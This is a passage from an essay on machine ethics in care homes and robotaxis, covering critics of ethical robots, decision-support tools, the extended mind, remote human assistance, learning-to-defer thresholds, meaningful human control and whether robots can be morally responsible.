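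Scheutz says any everyday situation can become a moral one if a robot's action or inaction could harm somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that, by this standard, even a kettle would need moral reasoning if it could leak its owner's personal data. They compare robots in care homes with therapy dogs. Trainers make sure a therapy dog is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Lawn mowers can injure people too, and manufacturers fit them with guards.

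Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if designers can't predict what a complex robot will do, they should limit where it works instead of giving it moral reasoning. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not have known which move it would make next, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see a contradiction in telling the public both that a robot needs moral reasoning because it is unpredictable and that people can trust it because it has moral reasoning.

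Some researchers hope that a moral robot would refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use an example to show how hard it is to say what a machine should prevent. A couple are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but it won't start because its breathalyser detects alcohol. However, the breathalyser is a simple machine with a fixed limit and does no moral reasoning. It strands her because it can't take her danger into account, so a defender of ethical robots could use the same example.

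Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills while academics study the issues. The Andersons continue to defend the work in their reply. Even if all the published reasons for building such robots are poor, one good case would shift the burden of proof back to the critics. The best candidate is still a decision that can't wait for a person.

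### When there is no time to ask

The critics can reply that people who won't be present can decide in advance. A doctor could sign an order that allows Scheutz's patient one dose of painkiller whenever the connection is down. A care home could adopt a policy that the robot calls a nurse if a resident refuses heart medicine, and calls a doctor if no nurse answers within ten minutes. The robot then only carries out a moral decision that the people who wrote the policy made earlier, when they had time to argue about it and consult residents and their families.

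A fixed policy and an ethical robot can be very similar, though. MedEthEx's rule covers 18 cases, so somebody could print it as an 18-row table, with each row marked "accept" or "try again". A robot that looked up the right row would behave exactly like one that calculated the answer. The important difference is whether a person approved the answer for that kind of case. The care-home manager made the decisions if she read and signed all 18 rows, but not if the program filled in 14 of them and nobody checked.

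The robot also has to determine which row applies. "If the resident is confused, call a nurse" is a fixed policy, but to follow it the robot must tell a confused man from a stubborn one, which takes some of the judgement the policy was supposed to make unnecessary. Policies are safer when they depend on things a robot can easily detect, such as an untouched pill or ten minutes without an answer, although the robot will then call the nurse more often than it needs to.

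For some jobs, no policy will be good enough. Sharkey would keep robots out of those jobs. The care home would then need a person to do them, and it might not be able to find one because there is a shortage of caregivers.

### Chrisley on robots without obligations

In *A human-centered approach to AI ethics* (2020), the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley objects to ethical robots because he holds that robots have cognitive states but no welfare or responsibility. The care robot might represent the fact that the man has refused his medicine, but nothing can go well or badly for the robot, and it isn't responsible for what follows. Chrisley therefore wants people to stop designing robots as if they were human ethical deliberators.

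In the abstract Stanford HAI published for his talk, Chrisley says that AI systems won't be the kind of thing that can have obligations or permissions for the foreseeable future. If he is right, a robot designed to work out its own obligations is built on the false assumption that it has any, however good its reasoning. The nurse and the care home have duties to the resident, and the robot is one of the tools they use to carry them out. Giving the robot the competence that Sharkey finds missing wouldn't change this.

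But Chrisley also rejects systems that merely turn an input signal into an output signal, as much of machine learning does. He thinks at least part of the process must have "deliberative structure", because ethics requires "counterfactual richness". A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if things had been different.

Suppose that two robots both leave the resident's room after he refuses a dose. Robot A has learned from examples to leave whenever somebody says no. Robot B predicts what would happen if it left and if it called a doctor, then chooses between them. Only robot B's behaviour depends on the facts that matter, because it would have called a doctor if the chart had recorded a collapse after his last missed dose.

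Chrisley's position fits a simple robot that plans well. His argument doesn't support the simplest robots, since one that calls a nurse whenever a pill stays in its cup may be too reactive for him. A robot can have deliberative structure without any moral concepts. For example, Winfield's consequence engine compares possible actions before choosing one, although nothing in its program represents an obligation. If people have already decided what counts as danger and how much each danger matters, the robot only has to work out how to achieve their aims, which a simple robot can do. But a robot that has to weigh a man's wish against a risk to his health is making a moral decision, whether or not its program contains anything like the word "ought".

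He adds that a robot's cognitive states may matter in judging what happened, even though they don't make the robot responsible. For instance, if investigators found from the robot's log that it had registered the man as asleep, they would have reason to look at its camera and whoever chose it before blaming the people who wrote the policy.

### Four ways to improve a person's judgement

If robots leave moral decisions to the nurse, the residents depend on how well she decides late at night with many other people to look after. A machine could help her in several ways without making the decision for her.

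The simplest way to support human judgement is to supply facts. Corti does this for emergency operators by finding signs of a heart attack in a caller's breathing and speech. A program for the nurse could show the estimated risk alongside the chart entry about the man's earlier collapse. But the choice of facts can influence her. If the screen shows the medical risk and leaves out the man's reasons for refusing, she will probably be more inclined to call a doctor.

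A machine could also check her decisions against her own principles. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser that works from the moral standards its user gives it. Suppose the nurse's standards include always calling a doctor when a confused resident refuses heart medicine. The adviser could alert her when she is about to make an exception. She may have a good reason, or she may just be tired. However, the adviser relies on her principles, so if she thought that old people's refusals never matter, it would help her override them consistently.

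Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose an assistant that asks Socratic questions. It might ask the nurse what she takes the man's "no" to mean, what would change her mind, and whether she would decide the same way about a resident she disliked. These questions could lead her to revise a bad principle even if she applies it every time, which a consistency check can't do. Answering them takes time, so this assistant would be more useful in training than during a night shift.

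In *A moral companion*, Yorick Wilks proposes an *ethical orthosis*, a machine that would explain people's own actions to them. In medicine, an orthosis is an external device that supports the body, whereas a prosthesis replaces a missing part. Wilks starts from the writer John Gray's claim that people don't normally calculate rules or consequences before they act. He agrees that human action is as opaque as the decisions of many machine-learning systems, so he would give people a device to help them understand why they acted as they did.

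It would rely on what Wilks calls a Companion, a program that talks with its owner for years and learns their habits, preferences and history. After the resident came to harm, for example, the Companion might tell the nurse that she rarely calls a doctor who has been curt with her. She could use that knowledge next time, and it could help her give the resident's family an honest account of the night.

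Wilks compares the orthosis with the court system, which also looks for the best explanation of what somebody did. But in court other people can dispute an explanation. The Companion could give the nurse a convincing but wrong account, and if Wilks is right that people can't see their own reasons clearly, she would struggle to notice. He also says the Companion might hold its owner's confessions. Investigators would want to read them, and a nurse who knew this might stop confiding in it.

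Unlike the critics, Wilks doesn't oppose ethical machines. He thinks they are possible and would need orthoses too. It is still uncertain whether people would keep thinking for themselves with so much help available, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Tools as parts of the mind

The nurse and her adviser are still separate. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) discuss tools that work so closely with a person's thinking that it no longer makes sense to treat them as an outside service. They build on the *extended mind thesis*, the idea that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this thesis popular in 1998.

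Clark and Chalmers argued that if two processes do the same computational work, we should treat them alike, whether they happen inside or outside the skull. If a man relies on a notebook just as other people rely on memory, the notebook is part of his memory. It must always be available, easy to consult and reliable, as the brain typically is. On their view the notebook is part of the man's thinking, which is a stronger claim than that tools influence how people think.

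The argument is hard to apply to tools that do something no brain can do, because there is no process inside the head to compare them with. One example might be a program that finds signs of a heart attack in breathing. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that other philosophers have defended the thesis in different ways, and they accept that tools can give people new abilities as well as replace lost ones.

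They define a *cognitive extender* as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled with a person and enables or improves their thinking. A person who loses the extender loses all of the improvement, or even more. An *AI extender* is one that uses artificial intelligence. Drugs don't count as cognitive extenders because they act inside the brain. A learned rule of thumb doesn't count either, because the person no longer needs anything outside their head.

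Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the person A and the tool E, and use the notation below to distinguish several relations between them. The care-home examples are invented.

| Notation | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ← E | The tool replaces the person | The program decides what to do about the refusal |
| A + E | Person and tool work together as two parties | The nurse and the program each give an opinion |
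| A[E] | The tool extends the person | The nurse works through the case with the program and checks its estimate against what she sees |
| AE | The person has learned to do what the tool does | The nurse can now estimate the risk herself |
| A[∅] | The extended person is without the tool | The program crashes during the nurse's shift |

Translation software can extend people's abilities or replace them, depending on how they use it. Someone who gives it a whole novel and accepts whatever comes back has handed over the job. But a person who knows a little of both languages might leave the easy sentences to the software, correct its mistakes and produce a better translation than either could alone. By this standard, a nurse who accepts any number on the screen has let the program replace her, even though her name is on the decision.

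Ienca (2017), in *Cognitive Technology and Human-Machine Interaction*, argues that the theory of the extended mind could be a foundation for both machine ethics and the ethics of human-machine hybrids. It could then cover both a care robot and a nurse who thinks with a program.

### Whose mistake it is

If the program is part of the nurse's mind, its mistakes might seem to be hers. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask who is responsible when a doctor extended by a diagnostic system makes a mistake. They don't settle the question, but they say people extended by a tool would plausibly remain responsible, which could dilute the developer's responsibility. Software licences already tend to put responsibility on the user.

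This would give companies a reason to use extended humans wherever the law forbids autonomous systems or requires human supervision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that banning only autonomous weapons would still allow extended "zombies", people whom others use to evade the ban.

However, a mistake can belong to the nurse's mind without being her fault. Suppose a small stroke had wiped out her memory of the man's collapse and she hadn't noticed. Nobody would blame her for the failure, even though it happened in her own brain. If a program should be treated the same way as a brain, an error in the program can excuse her too, provided she had no way of noticing it. She would be at fault if she knew the program was unreliable for patients on a new drug and trusted it anyway, just as she would be if she knew she forgot things at night and wrote nothing down.

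A program also differs from a memory because its supplier can change it overnight. If the program is part of the nurse's mind, an update that makes its risk estimates wrong damages the way she thinks, which makes the supplier's conduct worse. Hernández-Orallo and Vold themselves say that outsiders shouldn't interfere with an extended mind without permission. So accepting the extended mind thesis increases developers' responsibility, which the licences try to reduce.

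Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that people use pens and keyboards well without an explanation of how they work. The nurse may not need to know how her program calculates a risk either, but she needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. The translator who corrects the program has this kind of knowledge.

### Losing the skill

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will become worse at making them, which they call moral deskilling. They cite Aristotle, who believed that people need moral understanding to live a good life and gain it through practice. Their worry is about ethical robots, but it also applies to machines that give advice, because a nurse who takes her answers from a screen gets little practice making moral decisions.

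Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition allows for this by stating that a person may lose more than the tool gave them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse working alone recognizes 80 out of every 100 refusals that require a doctor, and that the program raises this to 95. After two years of relying on it, she would recognize only 70 without it. She catches 15 more refusals with the program than she did before she had it, but if it crashes, she will catch 25 fewer than she does with it. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo and Vold want certification to cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working, as well as its normal performance.

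The cited research on smartphones found that people differ in how readily they let a device do their thinking. That is far from showing that nurses lose their moral judgement, so deskilling is more a plausible fear than an established effect.

The case for simple robots depends on a person who can tell when the machine is wrong. If a nurse loses that ability, she is only signing off the program's decisions, which undermines the case. The program's developers designed it to estimate risks and may never have tested whether it makes good moral choices. The residents might then be better off with an openly ethical robot, since its developers would at least have had to consider how it should weigh a resident's wish against a risk.

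A care home could ask the nurse to record her own opinion before the program shows its estimate. It could also have her work some shifts without the program, but on the numbers above she would then miss 20 to 30 of every 100 dangerous refusals instead of five, which would put residents at greater risk. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would be safer, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator.

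## The case for robots that decide with human help

Keeping moral decisions with the nurse works only if there are enough nurses. Residents in a group of care homes might refuse 200 of the 10,000 doses of medicine they are offered every evening. In 180 of those cases, the right response would be obvious, because the pill is a vitamin or the resident only wants to finish dinner first. A robot could deal with those at once, and a person in another city could spend several minutes on each of the other 20. Without the robot, a few tired nurses would have to fit all 200 between their other duties.

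The best argument for human-assisted machine cognition is that the machine makes routine decisions quickly and at any hour, while people give their limited attention to the cases that need it. A human also stays connected to the result, because the robot can reach someone while there is still time to change the outcome. A machine that can detect its own uncertainty could refer even cases that nobody had anticipated, whereas a written policy could refer only those described in advance.

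### What a driverless taxi asks

Driverless taxis already work roughly like this. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their vehicles use remote staff, and Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and four others described similar procedures. When the vehicle's software can't confidently interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an operations centre. A worker looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software then checks the advice against current sensor data and either follows or rejects it.

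At Waymo, the simplest requests to workers are to check whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean, and harder ones are to find a way around an obstacle. Motional's vehicles stop and send a plan, which the worker approves or replaces. May Mobility's workers can approve a manoeuvre outside the behaviour the company has cleared in advance. This is the closest of these tasks to a moral decision, because the worker is permitting an exception to a rule. Public testimony to the Oregon Legislature in 2026 quotes Waymo comparing its service to a "phone-a-friend", which fits in that the car doesn't have to take the worker's advice.

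Six of the seven companies say that their staff don't drive the vehicles. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has never used it outside training. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 miles per hour to move a car out of a bad position. Whether staff drive the car or only advise it affects safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car that drives itself can wait longer than that for advice.

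The companies have some evidence that the machine handles the routine part well. Waymo claims in its letter that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the remote staff.

People can also do things after a crash that the software can't. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote worker in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries. The remote worker in the care-home case should also have a telephone for calling the emergency services.

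### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but it didn't hit anyone.

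All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office says the incident casts doubt on this, and asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or was looking at old images. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines, and the stop arms were out both before and after the worker answered. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

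A simpler explanation for the failed safeguard is that the software had no good way to check the worker's answer. It can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. But it asked about the bus because it couldn't settle the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting a confident "No". The car formally had the final say, as the robot does in the care-home case, but it moved because of the worker's mistake. A machine's right to refuse advice therefore protects people least on the questions it refers to humans.

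The incident gives little support to unaided human judgement either, since five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the Waymo car had done the right thing before it requested help, and would have kept doing so if it had waited.

### How often people help, and how many vehicles each one serves

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their vehicles need help, because all seven refused to give Markey the figure. Waymo calls it a trade secret and says the raw number would be misleading because its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies. That is a reason to publish both the total number of requests and the number the software resolves before a worker replies. Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. This shows that the software has improved at one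 task, but not how many requests the vehicles make.

Staffing gives a rough idea of how much human help robotaxis need. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The workers wait in a pool to answer requests, which usually take seconds, rather than watching particular cars. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per worker in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its competitor Pony AI has 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still has only three vehicles per worker.

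The Swedish magazine treats the ratio of vehicles to workers as a measure of how mature the technology is. The ratio could rise because vehicles need less help, which lets each worker serve more of them. But a company can also raise it by making its vehicles wait longer for help, and the difference becomes apparent only when many vehicles need help at once.

This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a rush of requests delayed the answers and made already congested streets worse. Some of the stuck cars blocked others, according to a post by Stanford CIS. Philip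 Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

If all 3,000 cars asked at the same moment and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 workers would need about 14 minutes to clear the queue. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla pointed to the blackout in a regulatory filing that praised its own US-based staff. But moving the workers to another country wouldn't shorten the queue. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, drew the more useful conclusion that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance. Markey's office has promised a bill.

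Care robots would also sometimes need human help all at once. A stomach bug could leave dozens of residents refusing their medicine within the same hour, and many of them really would be confused. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it can pull off the freeway and wait. A care robot can't wait as safely, because a patient who has missed a dose may get worse in the meantime.

### Remote operation of a household robot

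NEO, a humanoid home robot made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, relies on people in a different way. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X intends it to fold laundry, load dishwashers and tidy up. When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks through the robot's cameras and moves its body. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the employee can connect only at the booked time and after the owner lets them in. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected.

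So far, people have done much of NEO's work. The robot completed no task on its own during a day of testing by The Wall Street Journal in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can work unaided only on tasks of about 30 seconds. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has admitted that human operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mielnik, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), still expected operators to control the first robots in American homes. By late October the robot was on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

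While the employee is connected, the employee makes the decisions and NEO carries them out, so the robot isn't deciding with human help. The employee connects because the owner booked a session, not because NEO registered uncertainty. If NEO misjudges something between sessions, staff at 1X may never find out.

Remote operation could still suit a care home. The Robot Report has urged 1X to present NEO as a way for people to work at a distance, including in homes for the elderly. A worker who operated a robot to bring a resident his medicine might notice that he looked grey, as the person replaced by a delivery robot could have. But 1X promises to protect privacy by blurring people in the operator's view, so the worker couldn't see the resident's colour. The home would have to give up either that privacy or part of the benefit of having a human operator.

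Both kinds of company also use their workers' actions as training data. Each session with a 1X employee improves the model that controls NEO, and Motional uses routes that people have reviewed to reduce the need for help later. This makes scarce human judgement go further, since one answer can guide thousands of later decisions, but it can also spread mistakes. If the remote worker was wrong to judge one man clear-headed from a short clip, robots in other homes might learn to make the same error.

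### When a machine should ask

A robot that decides with human help should ask about some decisions but not all, because asking about every one would save nobody any work. Computer scientists have a method for choosing when to ask, called *learning to defer*. The program learns from past cases how often it and a person each make mistakes on each kind of case. It calculates the expected harm of a mistake by multiplying the harm the mistake would do by the chance of making it. It hands over a decision when the expected harm of deciding itself is greater than the expected harm of letting the person decide plus the burden of asking.

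Suppose the designers score the loss from a wrong decision about a refused dose at 100. For one kind of refusal, the robot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is 10. A remote worker is wrong 4 per cent of the time, which gives an expected loss of 4, and the wages and delay involved in asking add 3. The total of 7 is less than 10, so the robot asks. For an easier kind of refusal, the robot is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Its expected loss of 5 is less than 7, so it decides alone, even though the worker would make slightly fewer mistakes.

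The general rule is that the robot asks when

robot's error rate > person's error rate + (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

With these numbers the threshold is 4 per cent plus 3 per cent, or 7 per cent.

Whoever sets the penalties in this rule makes a moral choice, even though the rule looks like engineering. The table keeps the robot's error rate at 5 per cent, the worker's at 4 per cent and the penalty for asking at 3, and changes only how bad a mistake is assumed to be.

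| Cost of an error | Robot's expected loss | Worker's expected loss plus cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.4 | Robot decides alone |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | Robot decides alone |
| 300 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 50 | 43 | Robot asks |

The man, the robot and the worker are the same in every row. The man gets a human opinion only if somebody has set the value of harm to him above 300. That choice is harder to leave to the manufacturer because the company pays for asking, while the resident suffers most of the harm from a mistake. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, and so entered 10 instead of 100, would have a robot that asked for help only when it was wrong more than 34 per cent of the time.

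Designers also make a judgement when they give every error the same penalty. The robot can fail to call a doctor for a man who needs one, or it can call one for a man who has thought about his medicine and doesn't want it. A penalty of 100 for both treats them as equally bad.

Asking for human help can itself harm the man, because a stranger has to watch a clip of him in his bedroom, and he may hate that. If counting his loss of privacy raises the harm of asking from 3 to 8, the worker's total becomes 12, and the robot with a 10 per cent error rate decides alone. Taking his feelings seriously can therefore mean that no human considers his case. The residents might want to discuss this odd result before anyone enters the numbers.

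### When the machine is wrong about itself

All this depends on the robot's estimate of its own error rate. Suppose a new drug makes confused patients talk fluently. A robot trained before the drug existed might classify their refusals as easy cases and estimate its error rate at 5 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent. It would then decide alone, expecting a loss of 5, when the true expected loss is 20. If it had asked a human, the expected loss would have been 7.

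The opposite mistake, excessive doubt, does much less harm. A robot that is wrong 5 per cent of the time but assumes 10 per cent asks for help unnecessarily, which results in a loss of 7 instead of 5. With these numbers, overconfidence adds 13 to the loss per case and excessive doubt adds 2. An overconfident robot is also harder to catch, because it leaves no unanswered requests or annoyed workers, and its log is full of cases marked as easy.

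One remedy is to have people review some of the decisions that the robot is confident about. If it makes 5,000 such decisions a month, a person could check a random 100. About five would be wrong if the error rate were 5 per cent, and about 20 if it were 20 per cent, a difference large enough to notice even if the reviewer made some mistakes. This catches faults that affect many cases, but it would probably miss one that affected only a single resident.

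The person's error rate is no more certain than the robot's. The robot refers difficult cases, so a worker who is wrong 4 per cent of the time overall might be wrong on 15 per cent of those. Asking would then carry an expected loss of 18, and a robot that expects to lose 10 by deciding alone would do better not to ask. Fatigue could also cause errors, since Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. If the robot sends a proposed answer for approval, as Motional's vehicles do, the worker may simply go along with it, a tendency called automation bias.

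The rule also compares only two options, deciding and asking. The car at the school bus could have waited until the bus left, which would have caused a short delay. A designer who includes waiting as an option, and weighs its drawbacks, will sometimes find that it is better than the other two. Waiting is much more harmful when a man is sick.

### Meaningful human control

Learning to defer can reduce the number of mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is in charge. Philosophers have proposed *meaningful human control* as a standard for ensuring that someone is. *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a paper for the Dutch road authority, takes this idea from the debate about autonomous weapons and applies it to self-driving cars. Santoni de Sio wanted it to prevent unacceptable risks and to settle in advance who would be responsible for accidents.

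The control can be indirect. Santoni de Sio thought good design could preserve it in a car that a person sometimes drives, or one that a supervisor monitors continuously, possibly from a distance. He thought it was possible in principle in a fully automated car, but hard to achieve with the technology and law of the time. Waymo's workers don't monitor anything until a request arrives, so by his classification their cars are closer to full automation than to supervised driving.

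In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out the two standard conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understands the system.

In the care-home case, the people in charge have at least two reasons that should affect what the robot does. They want to respect a considered refusal, and they want a doctor for a man in serious danger. The robot responds to the first reason, because its decision could have changed if the worker had given a different answer about the man's state of mind. It responds badly to the second if it never looks at his chart, where a record of an earlier collapse would be a reason to call a doctor. A home could test for this by changing one fact at a time in a simulated case and checking whether the robot's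 choice changes when it should.

Tracing also fails if nobody understands the whole arrangement. The worker may not know what the robot will do with the answer, the programmers don't know the home, and the manager may have signed the contract without asking which refusals the robot refers to the worker. Recording a worker's name in the log doesn't meet the condition, and may only make that worker a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control.

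The home could fix much of this. It could give the robot access to the chart, tell the worker that "clear-headed" means no one will call a doctor, and let the worker call one anyway. It could also have the manager see how the referral rule and its costs work on past cases before approving them. Someone would then understand why the robot had left the man alone.

Meeting both conditions wouldn't have guaranteed a good outcome. Tracing connects a mistake to a person who understood the system, but people who understand a system can still make mistakes. A worker in Austin's school-bus case could have known exactly what the car would do after a "No" and still have misread the picture.

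### Robbins on opaque machines

Scott Robbins, who with van Wynsberghe criticized the reasons for building moral machines, thinks this discussion should focus on which decisions people should let machines make. Most proposals focus on the features of the machine or the position of the human. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) is concerned with machines whose reasons people can't inspect.

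Robbins distinguishes three kinds of decision by the words they use. A program that labels a man in a picture as "solitary" or "loitering" makes a *descriptive* decision, which a person can check. If it labels him "bad", the decision is *thin evaluative*, because the word expresses a judgement but describes almost nothing. "Suspicious" is *thick evaluative*, a word that both describes and evaluates him, and an opaque program may have applied it because of his race. Robbins would let such machines make only descriptive decisions. Otherwise, he argues, people lose control over both the judgement and which facts justify it.

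This is a serious objection to human-assisted machine cognition, because at present a human often supplies the description and the machine makes the decision. The car in Austin asked a human whether the signals were active, then decided whether to go. The care robot asks whether the man is confused, then decides for itself whether his wish outweighs the danger. Robbins would have the robot report that the man said no twice and gave the wrong day of the week, and have a person decide whether that amounts to a refusal the home should respect.

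A defender of the robot can reply that tracking doesn't require anyone to see inside the machine. If the robot's choices change when the relevant facts change, and stay the same when only the person's accent or skin colour changes, people have evidence that it responds to the right reasons. Bryson similarly says that developers can test a trained system without knowing what each part of it represents. But such tests cover only the differences somebody thought to try. A readable rule like the Andersons' would give more assurance, and Robbins's objection has much less force against it.

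The defender can also question how sharply description can be separated from evaluation. Someone chose to have the robot report that the man got the day of the week wrong, but not that he calmly explained that he dislikes the side effects. Both are descriptions, but a person who receives only the first will probably judge him confused. Whether the robot refers a case at all depends on the costs in the deferral rule, which are all evaluations. Restricting the robot to descriptive words would not remove these choices, so people would still have to review them.

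Robbins's restriction is easier to follow when there is time. When a child runs into the road, a car has no time to ask a person what to do, so people have to settle the values beforehand and test whether the software follows them. A refused evening dose usually leaves time for a person to judge. But if the home follows Robbins there, the robot only supplies facts and a person decides, as in the nurse's arrangement. The robot is then no longer deciding with human help, and the home needs enough people to do the nurse's job.

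## Whether a robot, or a person and robot together, can be responsible

A care home that can't hire enough nurses will let its robots make some decisions, and some of those decisions will turn out badly. When a bad decision leaves a responsibility gap, people can respond in roughly three ways. They can keep treating the robot as a tool and look harder for the human at fault, as Bryson would. They can also hold the robot responsible, or hold the robot and the people around it responsible together.

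Being convenient to blame doesn't make a robot responsible, either alone or together with a person. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a hurricane that causes huge damage for which people bear little responsibility. Nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. Anyone who wants to blame a robot must first show that it is the sort of thing that can be responsible.

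### Where a robot's values come from

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually point to an ability that robots lack. Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that robots can't suffer, which makes it hard to see what punishing one would mean. But engineers can always reply that a future robot will have the missing ability. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by imagining a robot with every ability in question. It is conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its actions and reflects critically on its own values. They argue that even this robot wouldn't be responsible.

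Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an autonomous agent can be morally responsible. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without an operator, but here the word means governing oneself by one's own values.
2. Whether an agent is autonomous depends on how it came by its values, as well as on what it is like now.
3. A value isn't truly an agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to have it.
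4. Every robot has at least one value of this kind, because engineers have to give it one.
5. A robot is therefore not responsible for actions rooted in that value.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Although the two women's minds are now alike in every relevant way, Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, nobody can tell whether an agent is autonomous just by examining its present state.

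Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele covers this possibility by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values and no power to shed them. Mele counts those values as compelled too, and Hakli and Mäkelä think engineers are in the devil's position. A robot that learns may surprise its designers, but it needs an objective before it can learn, such as a reward function, which gives the score that a learning program is built to increase. The engineers choose this objective, the robot can't drop it, and it guides everything the robot learns later.

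Parents also instil values, and nobody chooses their genes. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine a person's character, but say that the kind of cause matters. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question the army's aims and his own, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. He was able to shed the values his father gave him. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could even imagine the same story about a robot.

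This answers only part of the objection. Something in the son made the killing bother him, perhaps a concern for other people that he had never chosen and couldn't have shed. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a compelled value needn't come from an intentional agent, so it makes no difference if evolution gave him this concern. If having one value that can't be shed is enough to undermine responsibility, people aren't responsible either. If it isn't, a robot might use its built-in objective as a reason to reject its other values, as the son used his concern for others.

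Companies also pose a problem for the second premise. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, give four examples of organized groups that they consider morally responsible and that cause problems for existing accounts on which responsibility depends on an agent's history. Hakli and Mäkelä can consistently reply that they don't think groups are responsible in their own right, but anyone who is sure that companies can deserve blame has a reason to doubt the premise.

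The argument is much stronger against the care-home robot than against the imaginary one. The care-home robot favours the resident's wish because somebody set its weights, and it can't revise any of its values as the soldier's son did. Nothing in its program would let it conclude that it leaves too many old men alone.

### Doing wrong without deserving blame

The robot might still have done something wrong, even if nobody should blame it. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes a *deontic moral agent*, which can act wrongly, from a *responsible moral agent*, which can also deserve blame for it.

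Children show the difference between acting wrongly and being responsible for it. If a girl punches a classmate, people say that the punch was wrong, and they mean it literally, even when she isn't there to learn from hearing it. But they don't hold her responsible as they would an adult. One could object that she is slightly responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas an agent's actions either are or aren't open to judgements of right and wrong. Semler also describes a man who steals a colleague's dog because somebody forces him to. The theft is still wrong, although he isn't responsible for it.

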